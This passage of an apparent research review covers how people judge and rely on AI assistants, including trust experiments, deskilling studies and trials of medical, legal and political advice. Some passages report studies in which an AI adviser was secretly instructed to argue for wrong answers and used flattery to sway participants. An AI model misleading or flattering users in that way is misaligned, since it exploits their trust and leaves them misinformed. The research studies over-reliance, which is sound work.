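Blanchard and colleagues suggest that sources help because they reduce the effort of checking, whereas an explanation may make an answer feel complete without making it easier to evaluate. Warren and colleagues' interviewees preferred designs that showed the relevant excerpt from a source to ones that only gave a link. One said she would probably skip the sources if she was in a rush.

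### Making people think first

A cognitive forcing function is a feature that makes people stop and think before they see or accept advice, for example by delaying the advice or asking them to justify a decision. The idea comes from medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve the same purpose. These features are meant to work even on people who feel no doubt and would therefore ignore an optional button.

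In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues applied forcing functions to AI advice in an experiment on nutrition decisions. According to Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), forcing functions reduced over-reliance more than ordinary explanations did. But people often found the most effective designs frustrating, complex or cumbersome.

Ghosh and colleagues tested newer versions with 214 people who used an AI for writing tasks, such as analysing a long set of product reviews. The AI produced a plan and a draft. Before reviewing the draft, some participants answered short questions about the plan's assumptions. Others worked out how the result would change if a key step were different. A third group did both, and a fourth did neither.

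The questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance the most, without increasing mental effort. Doing both exercises was no better and may have been worse, so adding more interruptions doesn't necessarily make users more careful.

Forcing people to think may also change how much they rely on advice without helping them choose when to rely on it. Guo and colleagues found this when people made their own prediction before seeing an algorithm's.

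People are also poor judges of which interruptions help them. Participants in the study by Ghosh and colleagues thought the exercise about changing a step was more helpful than the one about assumptions, but the assumptions exercise was more effective.

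## Does experience teach people when to trust an assistant?

Forcing functions and verification tools take time with every answer. Users would need them less if they learned from experience when an assistant is reliable. Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments gave some reason to think they can, but the participants who got immediate feedback were also paid for correct answers.

### An adviser with a track record

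In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), Jones, Wong and colleagues varied the feedback and did not pay participants for accuracy. Participants answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, such as whether a billiard ball is smoother than the Earth would be if shrunk to the same size. They rated their confidence in each answer, then discussed five of the questions with an adviser that had hidden instructions to argue for one of the options.

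To give the adviser a track record, the researchers had it argue for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations, depending on the participant's group. In the fifth conversation it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers counted how many people switched to its answer. In the instructions, they warned everyone that the adviser might be wrong.

| Experiment | Told the right answer after each conversation? | Fifth question | Switched: adviser always right before | Switched: half right | Switched: always wrong |
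|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | One they were unsure about | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | No | One they were unsure about | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Yes | One they had right and were sure about | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3 | No | One they had right and were sure about | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| 4 | Yes | One they were sure about, right or wrong | 90% | 55% | not tested |

These figures are for conversations with an AI adviser. The first three experiments used GPT-4.5 with 123, 128 and 420 students, and the fourth used GPT-5 with US adults recruited online.

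With feedback, people relied much less on an adviser that had been wrong. Without feedback, the adviser's record made no measurable difference. In Experiment 3, the always-wrong adviser even did slightly better than the always-right one (48% against 38%), but that gap could easily be chance.

The very high figures in Experiments 1 and 2 are partly due to the choice of question. Participants were only about 20% confident in their first answer, and Jones and colleagues estimate that around 40% would have switched by chance. Experiment 3 was a harder test for the adviser, because participants started with the right answer and were 95% confident in it on average.

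Even feedback didn't make people very cautious when they were unsure. In Experiment 1, 61% still took the adviser's answer just after learning that it had been wrong four times in a row. They did notice the errors, rating the adviser's reliability at 2.5 out of 7. They were less able to say why it was so often wrong, and thought it was about as likely to be making honest mistakes as to have been instructed to mislead them.

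Experiment 3 also shows a drawback of learning from feedback. In the fifth conversation, the adviser always argued for the wrong answer, whatever its record. When feedback had shown the adviser to be reliable, 67% of people gave up a correct answer to follow it, compared with 38% when nobody had confirmed that its earlier answers were right. Feedback had taught people how far to trust the adviser, which is a matter of willingness (the criterion, c), but had not helped them recognise the one bad answer. This kind of learning works well when an assistant's past accuracy predicts whether its next answer will be right, but it does not protect people from the occasional mistake of an assistant that is usually right.

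Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI advisers starts high and is "lost rather than gained". It certainly starts high, since in Experiment 4 the AI won over 83% of the people who disagreed with it on the first question. But their evidence that a good record doesn't increase trust is weak. They compared a first question on which the adviser was usually right with a last question on which it was right only half the time. When they used a first question on which it was also right half the time, a good record raised its success at persuading people from 74% to 90%. The jump from 38% to 67% in Experiment 3 also suggests that a good record increases trust.

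### Who held out against the adviser?

People without feedback resisted some of the false answers. During the first four conversations in Experiment 3, the adviser persuaded 81% of the people who disagreed with it when it was right, and 48% when it was wrong. Yet by the fifth conversation, they trusted an adviser that had argued for four false answers as much as one that had argued for four true ones. Jones and colleagues suggest that people were sure enough to keep their own answer, but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

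People's resistance to false answers also depended on how confident they were beforehand. Across the four experiments, people who were 50% confident in their first answer were about as easy to move towards a false answer as a true one. At 90% confidence, the adviser's success rate was about 17 percentage points higher when it argued for the truth than when it argued for a false answer. This offers little protection to someone asking about a subject they don't know. Confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy on these questions, which the researchers had picked for their difficulty. People were wrong in 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence.

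Participants who said they enjoyed effortful thinking were harder to persuade, by about 4 percentage points for each standard deviation on the scale. Those who rated themselves more expert in a subject got more of its questions right at first, but were no better at resisting the adviser. Flattery was the tactic most closely linked to the AI's success, even when it came in the adviser's opening message. But the researchers didn't assign flattery at random, so it may not have caused people to switch.

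Some participants in Experiment 3 got a one-line hint from the AI, with no reasons and no chance to reply. Conversations persuaded 42% of people overall and hints 17%. With feedback, 25% followed a hint from a source that had always been right and 6% from one that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%. The track record mattered in much the same way for hints as for conversations, so people may have been learning whether the source's answers were reliable, without needing any rapport with it.

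In Experiment 4, some people got advice from another participant instead of the AI. Over all five conversations, people ended up with the AI's answer 83% of the time and the human adviser's answer 65% of the time. A good record helped the AI but made no measurable difference for the human advisers, who won over 51% of people on the last question after a perfect record and 45% after a mixed one. The human advisers were untrained and argued for a side that the researchers had picked at random, and their typical message was about a quarter as long as the AI's. The comparison shows that GPT-5 argued better than untrained people about physics puzzles. It doesn't show that people prefer advice because it comes from a machine, and about half of those with a human adviser thought they were talking to an AI.

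### Which questions ever get marked

Outside an experiment, nobody tells users whether an assistant's answers are right. Users can learn from an outcome only if they hear about it while they still remember the advice and can tell whether the advice caused it.

| Question to the assistant | Does the user learn whether the answer was right? |
|---|---|
| Why does this spreadsheet formula give an error? | Yes, within seconds |
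| What time does the museum close on Sunday? | Yes, if they go late enough in the day |
| Will this cream clear up my rash? | Partly, after some weeks, but the rash may have cleared up by itself |
| How should I word this job application? | Hardly, since one rejection can have many causes |
| Which pension fund should I choose? | After decades, if at all, and mixed up with the luck of the markets |
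| Why did the Roman Republic fall? | Only if they read further |
| Was I unfair to my sister? | Perhaps never |

A user who mostly gets feedback on the assistant's answers about spreadsheets may also trust its answers about pensions. The assistant is also likely to seem more accurate than it is, because users never discover many of its errors. If it gets ten answers in a hundred wrong and the user discovers two of them, it will seem 98% accurate.

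People learn slowly even when they get perfect feedback. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 US adults used a simulated assistant on three tasks of ten questions each. The assistant was right on 30% of the questions about grammar, 60% of those about travel plans and 90% of those about pictures. After each question, participants saw the correct answer and estimated the chance that the assistant would get the next one right.

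The researchers compared these estimates with those of an ideal learner, who uses the formula

new estimate = (S × starting estimate + right answers seen) ÷ (S + all answers seen)

S is the number of past answers that the starting estimate is worth. Suppose someone starts out expecting 80% of answers to be right, with S = 10, and then sees three right answers and seven wrong ones. The new estimate should be (8 + 3) ÷ 20, or 55%. Participants moved in the right direction but at about half the ideal rate, which would leave them at about 68% in this example.

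The average combines two kinds of response. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), a reanalysis, found that 67.3% of the estimates did not change after feedback. When people did change their estimate, they moved it by nearly the ideal amount on average. People whose estimates stayed the same may still have learned something, because people round their answers, get tired, or leave a slider alone when their opinion has shifted only slightly.

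Participants also carried their beliefs from one task to the next. Someone who finished a task 10 percentage points more confident in the assistant began the next task 3 to 4 points more confident. Some carry-over is reasonable when the same system does both tasks, but here the assistant's accuracy at grammar did not predict its accuracy with pictures. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reported that people similarly expected older systems' abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they weren't.

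### Meeting an error, and looking for one

Many users have noticed an assistant hallucinating at least once, which is a form of feedback. For *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe surveyed 192 people, nearly all in Germany, Switzerland and Austria, in December 2024 and January 2025. Of the 187 who used assistants, 68% had come across a hallucination and another 14% weren't sure. One respondent wrote, "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected."

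When asked how hallucinations had affected their trust, 49% of respondents said it was unchanged, 20% said it had fallen slightly and 31% said it had fallen a lot. Some of the last group lost their trust during the survey, when they saw its example of a hallucination. In the same survey, 38% said they always verify answers, 51% said they do so selectively and 11% said they never do. Several said they check more when a mistake would matter, such as in a university essay.

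Ryser and colleagues read these replies as a sign that users calibrate their trust to the situation. The survey can't establish that because it didn't measure how accurate the assistants were on the questions people asked. Someone who verifies essays but trusts shopping advice is responding to the stakes, and may still misjudge how often either kind of answer is false. The researchers also recruited respondents through their university, LinkedIn and email, and some who said they always verify answers admitted relying on AI summaries without checking them.

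Users could also look for errors. In *How Probing for Problems and Bias Affects Perceptions of AI Chatbot Trustworthiness*, Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked 254 people in the US to investigate whether a chatbot gave problematic, questionable or unfair responses. In 551 conversations, participants mostly tried topics from their everyday use and often didn't find the problems they expected. Afterwards they rated the chatbot as more trustworthy than before, whether or not they had found anything wrong. People who trusted it more at the start were less likely to flag problems.

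According to the University of Maryland's *Rethinking the “Charisma Trap” in Human-AI Interaction*, many participants treated the session as their own test of the chatbot and concluded that it had passed. But finding no problem is good evidence that none exists only if the search would probably have found one. Suppose a user thinks there is a 50% chance that a chatbot is biased in some way, and that a few trick questions would have a 20% chance of exposing the bias if it exists. If the questions reveal nothing, the user should still think there is about a 44% chance of bias. Participants tended to look for blatant faults, such as open political favouritism or help with crimes, so their searches were even weaker evidence that the chatbot had no subtle ones.

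Higher trust is harder to justify after finding a problem, although a participant who had expected something worse might reasonably be reassured. The chatbot was also fluent, quick and useful throughout, and Tolsdorf and colleagues think people took these qualities as signs of trustworthiness.

### Does using AI weaken people's own judgment?

People who can work out an answer themselves have a way to catch an assistant's mistakes. A widely reported study from the MIT Media Lab suggests that regular use might weaken that ability. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) followed 67 people through three sessions over four weeks. In each session, participants judged whether four news headlines with pictures were real or fake, discussed them with a chatbot built on GPT-4o, and judged them again. Finally, they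 judged new items alone. The chatbot argued for the correct verdict, and the researchers had in advance removed the items it got wrong.

Talking to the chatbot raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points. But when people judged new items alone right afterwards, their accuracy was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0, almost entirely because they took fake items for real.

From participants' written comments, the researchers classed 18 of the 67 (27%) as having started out sceptical and come to feel that the AI was teaching them. One wrote in the first session that they had learned nothing from the AI, but by week 4 said it had given them the habit of comparing several sources. The reported drop in accuracy is for the whole sample, so it doesn't show that these 18 people got worse.

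The 15-point drop is measured from week 0's final round, after participants had already talked to the chatbot. MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* incorrectly describes it as a decline from before the study started. Scores from the beginning of each session are a better measure of lasting skill. They fell by 6.8 points over the four weeks, which could be chance (the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7).

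The study is also small. Of 105 recruits, 28 dropped out and the researchers excluded 10 for failing attention checks. Each person judged only four new items at the end of a session, so a drop of 15.3 points is about 0.6 of an item per person. Most importantly, no comparison group did the same task without a chatbot. Participants may have done worse by the third session because they were bored after discussing four news items at length. The study is fairly good evidence that the chatbot didn't teach people to spot fake news, and much weaker evidence that it made them worse at it.

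Experiments with comparison groups give better evidence of harm, though they tested a different skill. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three such experiments with 1,222 people, two on fractions and one on reading comprehension. In the fraction experiments, some participants had an assistant built on GPT-5 that had the solutions. The researchers removed it without warning before the last three problems.

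In the first experiment, people who had used the assistant then solved 57% of the problems, compared with 74% for those who had worked alone throughout. That gap is probably too large, because the researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three practice problems, and weak participants with the assistant could pass by copying. The second experiment, with 585 participants, instead used a pretest that everyone took unaided. The figures were then 71% and 77%, a smaller gap but still unlikely to be due to chance.

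The loss appeared after 10 to 15 minutes, so it may reflect reluctance to make an effort once the help is gone more than forgotten skill. It was concentrated among the 61% of assistant users who said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people who never had the assistant. But participants chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked for answers may have been less motivated from the start, even though they had done about as well on the pretest.

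## How do people fare when they consult AI about health, law or news?

The people in the fraction experiments had a clear question with one right answer. Someone who asks an AI about a bad headache has to decide which symptoms to mention, read a reply that may name several illnesses, and then decide whether to take a painkiller or call an ambulance. Experiments that supply both the question and the answer leave out most of these steps.

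### Ten medical scenarios

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 1,298 UK adults. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. The doctors agreed on the right level of care for each, on a five-step scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions each patient might have.

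Participants read a scenario as if they were the patient, chose a level of care and named the conditions they had considered. Three groups had to consult a language model before answering. The control group could use anything they would normally use at home, and most relied on web search or their own knowledge. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the scenario | Named one in conversations with participants | Right level of care when given the scenario |
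|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

People using these models named a relevant condition themselves less than 34.5% of the time. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high, which means it did so less than half the time. The groups did not differ measurably in how often they chose the right level of care. About 43% of all these choices were right, compared with 20% for random guessing, and people in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the case was.

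Scoring explains part of the gap between the models and their users. An answer needed only one relevant condition to count as correct, and participants named just 1.33 conditions on average, so a model that listed several had a better chance of including a relevant one. The models also received every detail the doctors had written. But neither advantage explains why people with a model named relevant conditions less often than people without one.

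### Where the conversations broke down

The first problem was that users left out necessary information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely, and 16 of them began with an incomplete message. In seven of those 16, the user mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes in response to a question from the model.

Patients also leave things out when they talk to doctors, because they don't know which symptoms matter, but doctors are trained to ask. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients. In 66 cases, doctors had already reached their final diagnosis after reading the referral letter and questioning the patient.

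Small differences in wording could also change the advice. The New York Times' *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) prints GPT-4o's replies to two participants who described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar messages. One participant wrote that the headache was the worst ever and had come on suddenly, and GPT-4o told them to go to the emergency room. It told the other that they might have a migraine or tension headache and should rest in a dark, quiet room.

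Some errors did not result from users leaving out information. In one conversation, a model recommended that a UK participant call a partial US phone number and also Australia's emergency line. In two others, a model first answered correctly, then added wrong answers when the user gave more detail.

The second problem was that users often missed the relevant conditions in the reply. Models named a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, so even if every relevant condition that users listed came from the model, they picked it up only about half the time. An average of 2.21 conditions came up per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Of the conditions that users listed, 38.7% were relevant, so they would have done nearly as well by picking from the model's suggestions at random.

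A rough calculation suggests that missing relevant suggestions lowered users' performance more than describing symptoms imperfectly did. If users had described their symptoms perfectly but still picked up only half of the relevant suggestions, they would have named a relevant condition about 48% of the time, much like the control group. If they had picked up every relevant suggestion in the conversations they actually had, they would have named one 69% of the time.

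This looks like the opposite of Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments, where people followed most of what the assistant told them. That is probably because the assistant in those experiments gave one definite answer, while a medical reply often contains several possibilities and leaves the user to choose. Two participants seem to have chosen by treating the model like a person, and one of them explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another used a better method, holding back a detail and later using it to test the model's suggestions.

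*Technology-supported self-triage decision making* (Kopka, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a German experiment that gave 600 laypeople descriptions real patients had written of their own symptoms. Participants chose between emergency care, a doctor's appointment and self-care, then chose again after seeing advice from either ChatGPT or Ada, an app designed to assess symptoms and suggest where to seek care. The researchers had obtained the advice beforehand and had given ChatGPT the full descriptions, which removed the first problem because participants could not leave anything out.

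Ada's advice raised accuracy from 53.2% to 64.5%, but ChatGPT's left it almost unchanged (54.8% before, 54.2% after). In separate interviews, some users complained of generic responses or felt overwhelmed by too much information. ChatGPT's advice may also have been little better than the participants' own judgment. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2025) reviewed 19 studies of decisions about where to seek care. Language models were right 57.8% to 76.0% of the time and laypeople 47.3% to 62.4%, so a user who copies a model's advice about where to seek care may gain only a little.

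### Would newer models do better?

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and all three models they tested are now obsolete. Newer models have more medical knowledge, but the old ones could already name a condition in 95% of cases, so a lack of medical knowledge was not the main obstacle to users naming one. Newer models would help more by asking better questions and making clear which possibility to act on.

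Most evidence on newer systems comes from tests without a human user, which can be misleading. When Bean and colleagues repeated their trial with a language model playing the patient, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did. The simulated patients' scores on a scenario also did not predict how real people would do on it.

With that caution in mind, the newer tests still show many errors. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a study of ChatGPT Health, a consumer product, in which the advice was not urgent enough in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too urgent in 64.8% of cases that people could have treated at home. Users can't correct for both kinds of error by always being more careful than the assistant recommends, because that would make them overreact even more in the cases they could treat at home.

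*Millions Ask Chatbots About Their Health. Too Many Answers Could Hurt Them* (Klaus and MacCarthy, 2026) reports results from NOHARM, a test of 100 clinical cases with answers set by a panel of 29 physicians. The best model, GPT-5.5, gave advice that could cause severe harm in 8.9% of its responses, and the worst, Llama 4 Maverick, did so in 24.5%. These rates may differ from the risks patients face, though Klaus and MacCarthy treat them as the same. The risk would be higher if patients described their cases less well than the test does, and lower if they ignored bad advice.

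AI answers can also get worse as a conversation goes on. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) used real exchanges between patients and physicians on Reddit to test five models, including GPT-5. The share of wrong answers roughly tripled between the patient's first question and the third. Part of the reason may be that follow-up questions are harder, but a wrong answer also made another one later in the conversation 1.9 to 6.1 times as likely. Users who ask follow-up questions to clear up a doubt may therefore get worse answers than their first.

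Developers can design assistants to guide the conversation. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) compared a plain chatbot with two assistants that led people through structured preparation for a doctor's appointment. Researchers offered the study to 5,960 US adults through the Google Health app. Clinicians rated the structured conversations as more comprehensive, better suited to the patient and about equally safe. Users of the structured assistants more often felt prepared and confident about what to ask. However, the study measured how prepared people felt, and they can feel well prepared even after a bad conversation.

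Two other trials address the question more directly. Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, which finished in July 2025, enrolled 6,360 people to compare an AI assistant with ordinary web search. Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Improving AI-Assisted Medical Diagnosis and Triage by the General Public* is recruiting people to test a structured interface designed to fix the two problems Bean and colleagues found.

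Many patients see a doctor after consulting a chatbot, and the doctor may catch its mistakes. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) reports a field experiment that gave some patients access to a chatbot and followed them through medical records and surveys. It found that patients with access were less satisfied overall, found communication with their physician less smooth and were less inclined to follow the physician's advice. Whether this harmed them depends on who was right when the chatbot and the physician disagreed.

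### Can readers tell a good medical answer from a bad one?

In Bean and colleagues' trial, users had to ask the question and interpret the reply. *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) tested only how people interpret replies. The researchers took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer patients, and had GPT-3 answer them as well. Four physicians rated the AI's answers, which the researchers then sorted into high accuracy (56%) and low accuracy (44%). They showed three groups of about 100 laypeople a mixture of doctors' answers and both kinds of AI answer.

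The first group tried to identify who had written each answer and were right about half the time, which is no better than chance. They were about as confident when wrong as when right. The second group judged the answers without being told who had written them.

| Answer written by | Called valid | Trustworthiness (out of 5) | Would follow the advice (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.00 |
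| AI, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Doctor | 81% | 3.85 | 3.68 |

The differences in willingness to follow the advice could be due to chance. If calling an answer "valid" counts as accepting it, readers' d′ for telling accurate AI answers from inaccurate ones was about 0.5, close to the 0.43 from Berger and colleagues' pooled experiments. These readers could tell the two apart a little, but they accepted so many answers that this ability hardly protected them.

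The low-accuracy answers may have been better than their label, however. They included answers that most of the physicians had marked only as "maybe" accurate. The physicians also knew that an AI had written the answers, which seems to have lowered their ratings. Three of the four also rated the doctors' answers, and they scored the AI's as less accurate. Six other physicians, who didn't know the source of any answer, found no measurable difference. Some laypeople who accepted a "low accuracy" answer may therefore have been less gullible than the study suggests.

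Readers who preferred the AI's answers to the doctors' weren't necessarily mistaken, because many of the doctors' answers were hurried forum posts with typing errors, and readers found them harder to understand.

Newer models make fewer mistakes than GPT-3, but this doesn't make readers better at judging their answers. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), ten laypeople and five physicians rated the same answers to patients' questions from several newer models. The laypeople liked all the models about equally. They found ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians rated those answers as more accurate and complete. They trusted Gemini's answers more when physicians rated them as more accurate. With so few raters, neither pattern is reliable.

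### Legal advice from a lawyer or a chatbot

Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024), in *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers*, put 18 questions about UK traffic, planning and property law to GPT-4o and to lawyers specialising in those fields. In their first experiment, 100 UK residents read advice on all 18 cases, half from GPT-4o and half from the lawyers, and rated from 1 to 9 how confident they would feel acting on it.

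People who weren't told the source were more willing to act on the AI's advice than on the lawyers' (7.23 against 6.74). A second experiment with 78 people found a smaller gap in the same direction (7.08 against 6.82). People who knew the source rated the two almost equally (7.42 for the AI and 7.30 for the lawyers), so labels removed the AI's advantage but did not make people prefer a lawyer.

A third group of 110 people tried to identify whether the source was the AI or the lawyer. They did slightly better than chance, scoring 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But recognising an AI's style doesn't help a reader who doesn't know whether the AI or the lawyer is more likely to be right.

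Nobody checked the accuracy of the advice, so the experiments can't show that people preferred worse advice, but some of the published examples suggest how they might have. In one, a homeowner wanted a metal fence, but the council insisted on plain timber. GPT-4o cited two Acts of Parliament and advised the homeowner to comply. The lawyer said that a fence within certain height limits normally needs no planning permission, whatever its material or colour, unless the property is listed or in a specially protected area. If the lawyer was right, a homeowner who followed the AI's advice might have given up the fence unnecessarily.

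In another example, a user asked about a ticket under the "Road Traffic Offenses law". GPT-4o repeated the name and reasoned from it. The lawyer presumed the user meant the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984 and answered on that basis. A layperson who gets a law's name wrong is unlikely to notice when an assistant repeats the mistake.

The AI's advice was shorter than the lawyers' on average (124 words against 170), so length can't explain its appeal, though it might in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments. The AI's advice was also harder to read by a standard formula, and Schneiders and colleagues suggest that people may have mistaken complexity for quality. The lawyers were working unpaid and on an unusual task, since they rarely give a client one paragraph of advice.

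### Learning about politics

People did better with AI when they used it to research political issues. For *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search* (2025), Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues first surveyed 2,499 eligible UK voters just after the July 2024 general election. Of those who used chatbots, 32% had used one to look up current affairs or political issues before the election, or 13% of all eligible voters. Only 9% mentioned chatbots when asked to name their sources of political information. Among people who had used chatbots for political information, 87% thought the information was accurate, though many would have had no independent way of knowing.

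The researchers, most of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute, then ran a randomised trial with 1,147 people. Participants rated how much they agreed with true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid-19. They researched two of the topics with either web search or one of three assistants (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral), and then rated all the statements again. The other two topics served as a comparison.

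Researching statements, with or without an AI assistant, made people believe true ones slightly more and false ones slightly less. On the seven-point scale, belief in true statements rose by about 0.1 points, and belief in false ones fell by between 0.1 and 0.2 points. People with an assistant finished in roughly 18 minutes, compared with 20 for those without one.

Luettgau and colleagues' data are consistent with their conclusion that AI and search work equally well, but do not establish it. They decided in advance to treat any difference within 0.05 of zero as negligible. Their estimate was 0.02 in the AI's favour, with a plausible range from −0.09 to 0.13, compared with an estimated effect of 0.26 for doing research at all. Equality is the best guess, but the assistants could have been noticeably better than search or somewhat worse. The trial is evidence against the fear that people who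 ask a chatbot about politics will come away believing more falsehoods. In a further trial with 1,711 people, GPT-4o did no measurable damage to people's knowledge even when instructed to flatter or persuade them (the section after next covers its power to change opinions).

Web search was the main alternative to AI in both this trial and Bean and colleagues'. People with AI did about as well as the comparison group in this trial, but were worse at naming conditions in Bean and colleagues'. The tasks differed, however. Someone researching immigration had already seen the statements and could ask about them almost word for word, while someone playing a patient had to work out which symptoms mattered and then choose among several diagnoses. The political topics had also been in the news for years, so the models had probably been trained on plenty of accurate text about them.

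Assistants do much worse on some other subjects. HealthDay's *Chatbots Do Not Perform Well for Misinformation Prone Health Topics* (2026) reports a February 2025 audit of five popular chatbots. Tiller and colleagues asked them 50 questions on subjects that attract false claims, such as stem cells, vaccines and nutrition. Two experts judged 49.6% of the answers to be problematic, and 19.6% highly problematic. Someone who believed everything a chatbot said might have left the political trial slightly better informed, but would have accepted a highly problematic answer to about one in five of the audit's questions.

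## Does knowing how language models work help people judge them?

Chatbots are much more reliable on some topics than on others, and users can't easily tell in advance how reliable a chatbot will be on theirs. One popular remedy is teaching the public how AI works. Gottfried and colleagues note that more people are calling for AI literacy, which here means knowledge of how AI systems work and where they fail, as measured by a test.

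AI literacy courses usually teach both how a model produces text and which questions it tends to get wrong. The experiments are easier to understand if we separate these two kinds of knowledge from each other and from knowledge of the question's subject.

### What people think a chatbot is doing

The share of Americans who have heard a lot about AI rose from 26% in 2022 to 48% in February 2026, according to Gottfried and colleagues. When asked what technology AI brings to mind, about three in ten think first of chatbots, and only 8% think of robots or science fiction.

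In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, a US think tank, and Tavern Research polled 2,301 US adults. *How do people think AI works?* (Mishra, 2026) analyses the full dataset. About 86% knew that chatbots write and answer questions with text, but fewer knew how a chatbot works. The pollsters also asked what a chatbot is doing when it responds to a question. The last column of the table below, which was not part of the poll, gives what a user might reasonably expect if each answer were true.

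| What the chatbot is doing | Chose this | What a user might then expect |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up the exact answer in a database | 45% | A correct record or no result at all |
| Guessing which words come next, from learned patterns | 28% | A plausible answer, whether or not the model has the fact |
| Following a script of prewritten responses | 21% | An answer that somebody at the company has approved |
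| Passing the question to a person who writes the answer | 6% | An author who understood the question and would admit to being unsure |

Someone picking at random among four options would choose word prediction 25% of the time, so many of the 28% who chose it may have guessed. Using a chatbot doesn't seem to teach people what it does. Regular users did no better on that question (27%). About half of the public (51%) knew that generative AI can make things up, and users were no more likely to know this than non-users (49% and 52%).

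The belief that a chatbot looks up its answers in a database is the most common misconception and probably the most harmful. A database with no entry for Kalai's birthday would return nothing, so a user who thinks a chatbot works this way will take a specific date as proof that the chatbot found the date in its records. Mishra suspects that the misconception leads to unwarranted trust, but doesn't report whether people who hold it trust chatbots more. The belief is partly right, since many assistants search the web, but their answers may not match the pages they retrieve.

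For *Where Information Comes From*, the Center for News, Technology & Innovation interviewed people in the US and India who used chatbots every week, and watched them use chatbots on a shared screen. Most took the presence of sources as a sign that an answer was accurate, and assumed that the chatbot had "read" and "understood" them. One American saw no need to check because "you can always double check if you want to". An Indian interviewee called chatbots "nothing but a library". Others in India used chatbots to escape the bias of the news media, although the models learn largely from what those media publish. Interviews like these can't measure how common such reasoning is.

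### Why "it predicts the next word" is not enough

Word prediction was the best of the four answers in the poll, but it leaves out post-training, the provider's hidden instructions and web search. It also applies equally to every answer. A model produces the capital of France and a made-up birthday by the same process, so a person who knows only about word prediction has a reason to doubt both but no reason to doubt the birthday more. In signal detection terms, this knowledge could make people less willing to accept answers (the criterion, c) without making them any better at telling right answers from wrong ones (d′).

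Knowing how language models work can even mislead people. Kelly and colleagues found that models did well at logical deduction and poorly at counting mugs in a picture, but someone who takes "guessing the next word" literally might expect the opposite.

A fuller explanation of how the models work helps more. For example, Kalai and colleagues' rule of thumb about rare facts gives users reason to doubt an answer about a little-known person more than one about a president. But few lay users will infer from "it predicts words" that they should be careful with obscure birthdays unless somebody tells them, and that warning doesn't need to mention prediction.

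### Do people who know less about AI trust it more?

*Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) reports seven studies in which people who scored lower on multiple-choice tests of AI knowledge were usually keener on AI. Most people expect the opposite. In each of four groups asked, 64% to 74% predicted that people who know more about AI would want to use it more.

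In one study, 234 undergraduates saw a sample of ChatGPT's writing and said how they would use such a tool for four assignments, from not at all to handing in its text unchanged. In another, 1,006 people chosen to represent US adults said whether they would prefer a person or an AI for tasks such as creating a recipe or coming up with a funny story. In both, people who scored lower on AI knowledge leaned further towards AI, but the differences were modest. People who scored one standard deviation lower gave ratings more favorable to AI by about 0.2 points on the students' five-point scale and nearly half a point on the other study's seven-point scale. In a third study, on general attitudes to AI products, the difference was less than a tenth of a point.

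Tully and colleagues' explanation is that AI seems magical to people who don't know how it works. A person who can't see how a machine could judge jokes without a sense of humour is more impressed when it does. Low scorers agreed more with statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems like wizardry", but in the representative sample this sense of magic accounted for only about 10% to 30% of the link between knowledge and preference. An experiment that varied the tasks gives the explanation better support. Low scorers were more willing than high scorers to leave tasks to AI when the tasks seemed to need distinctly human traits, and less willing when they didn't.

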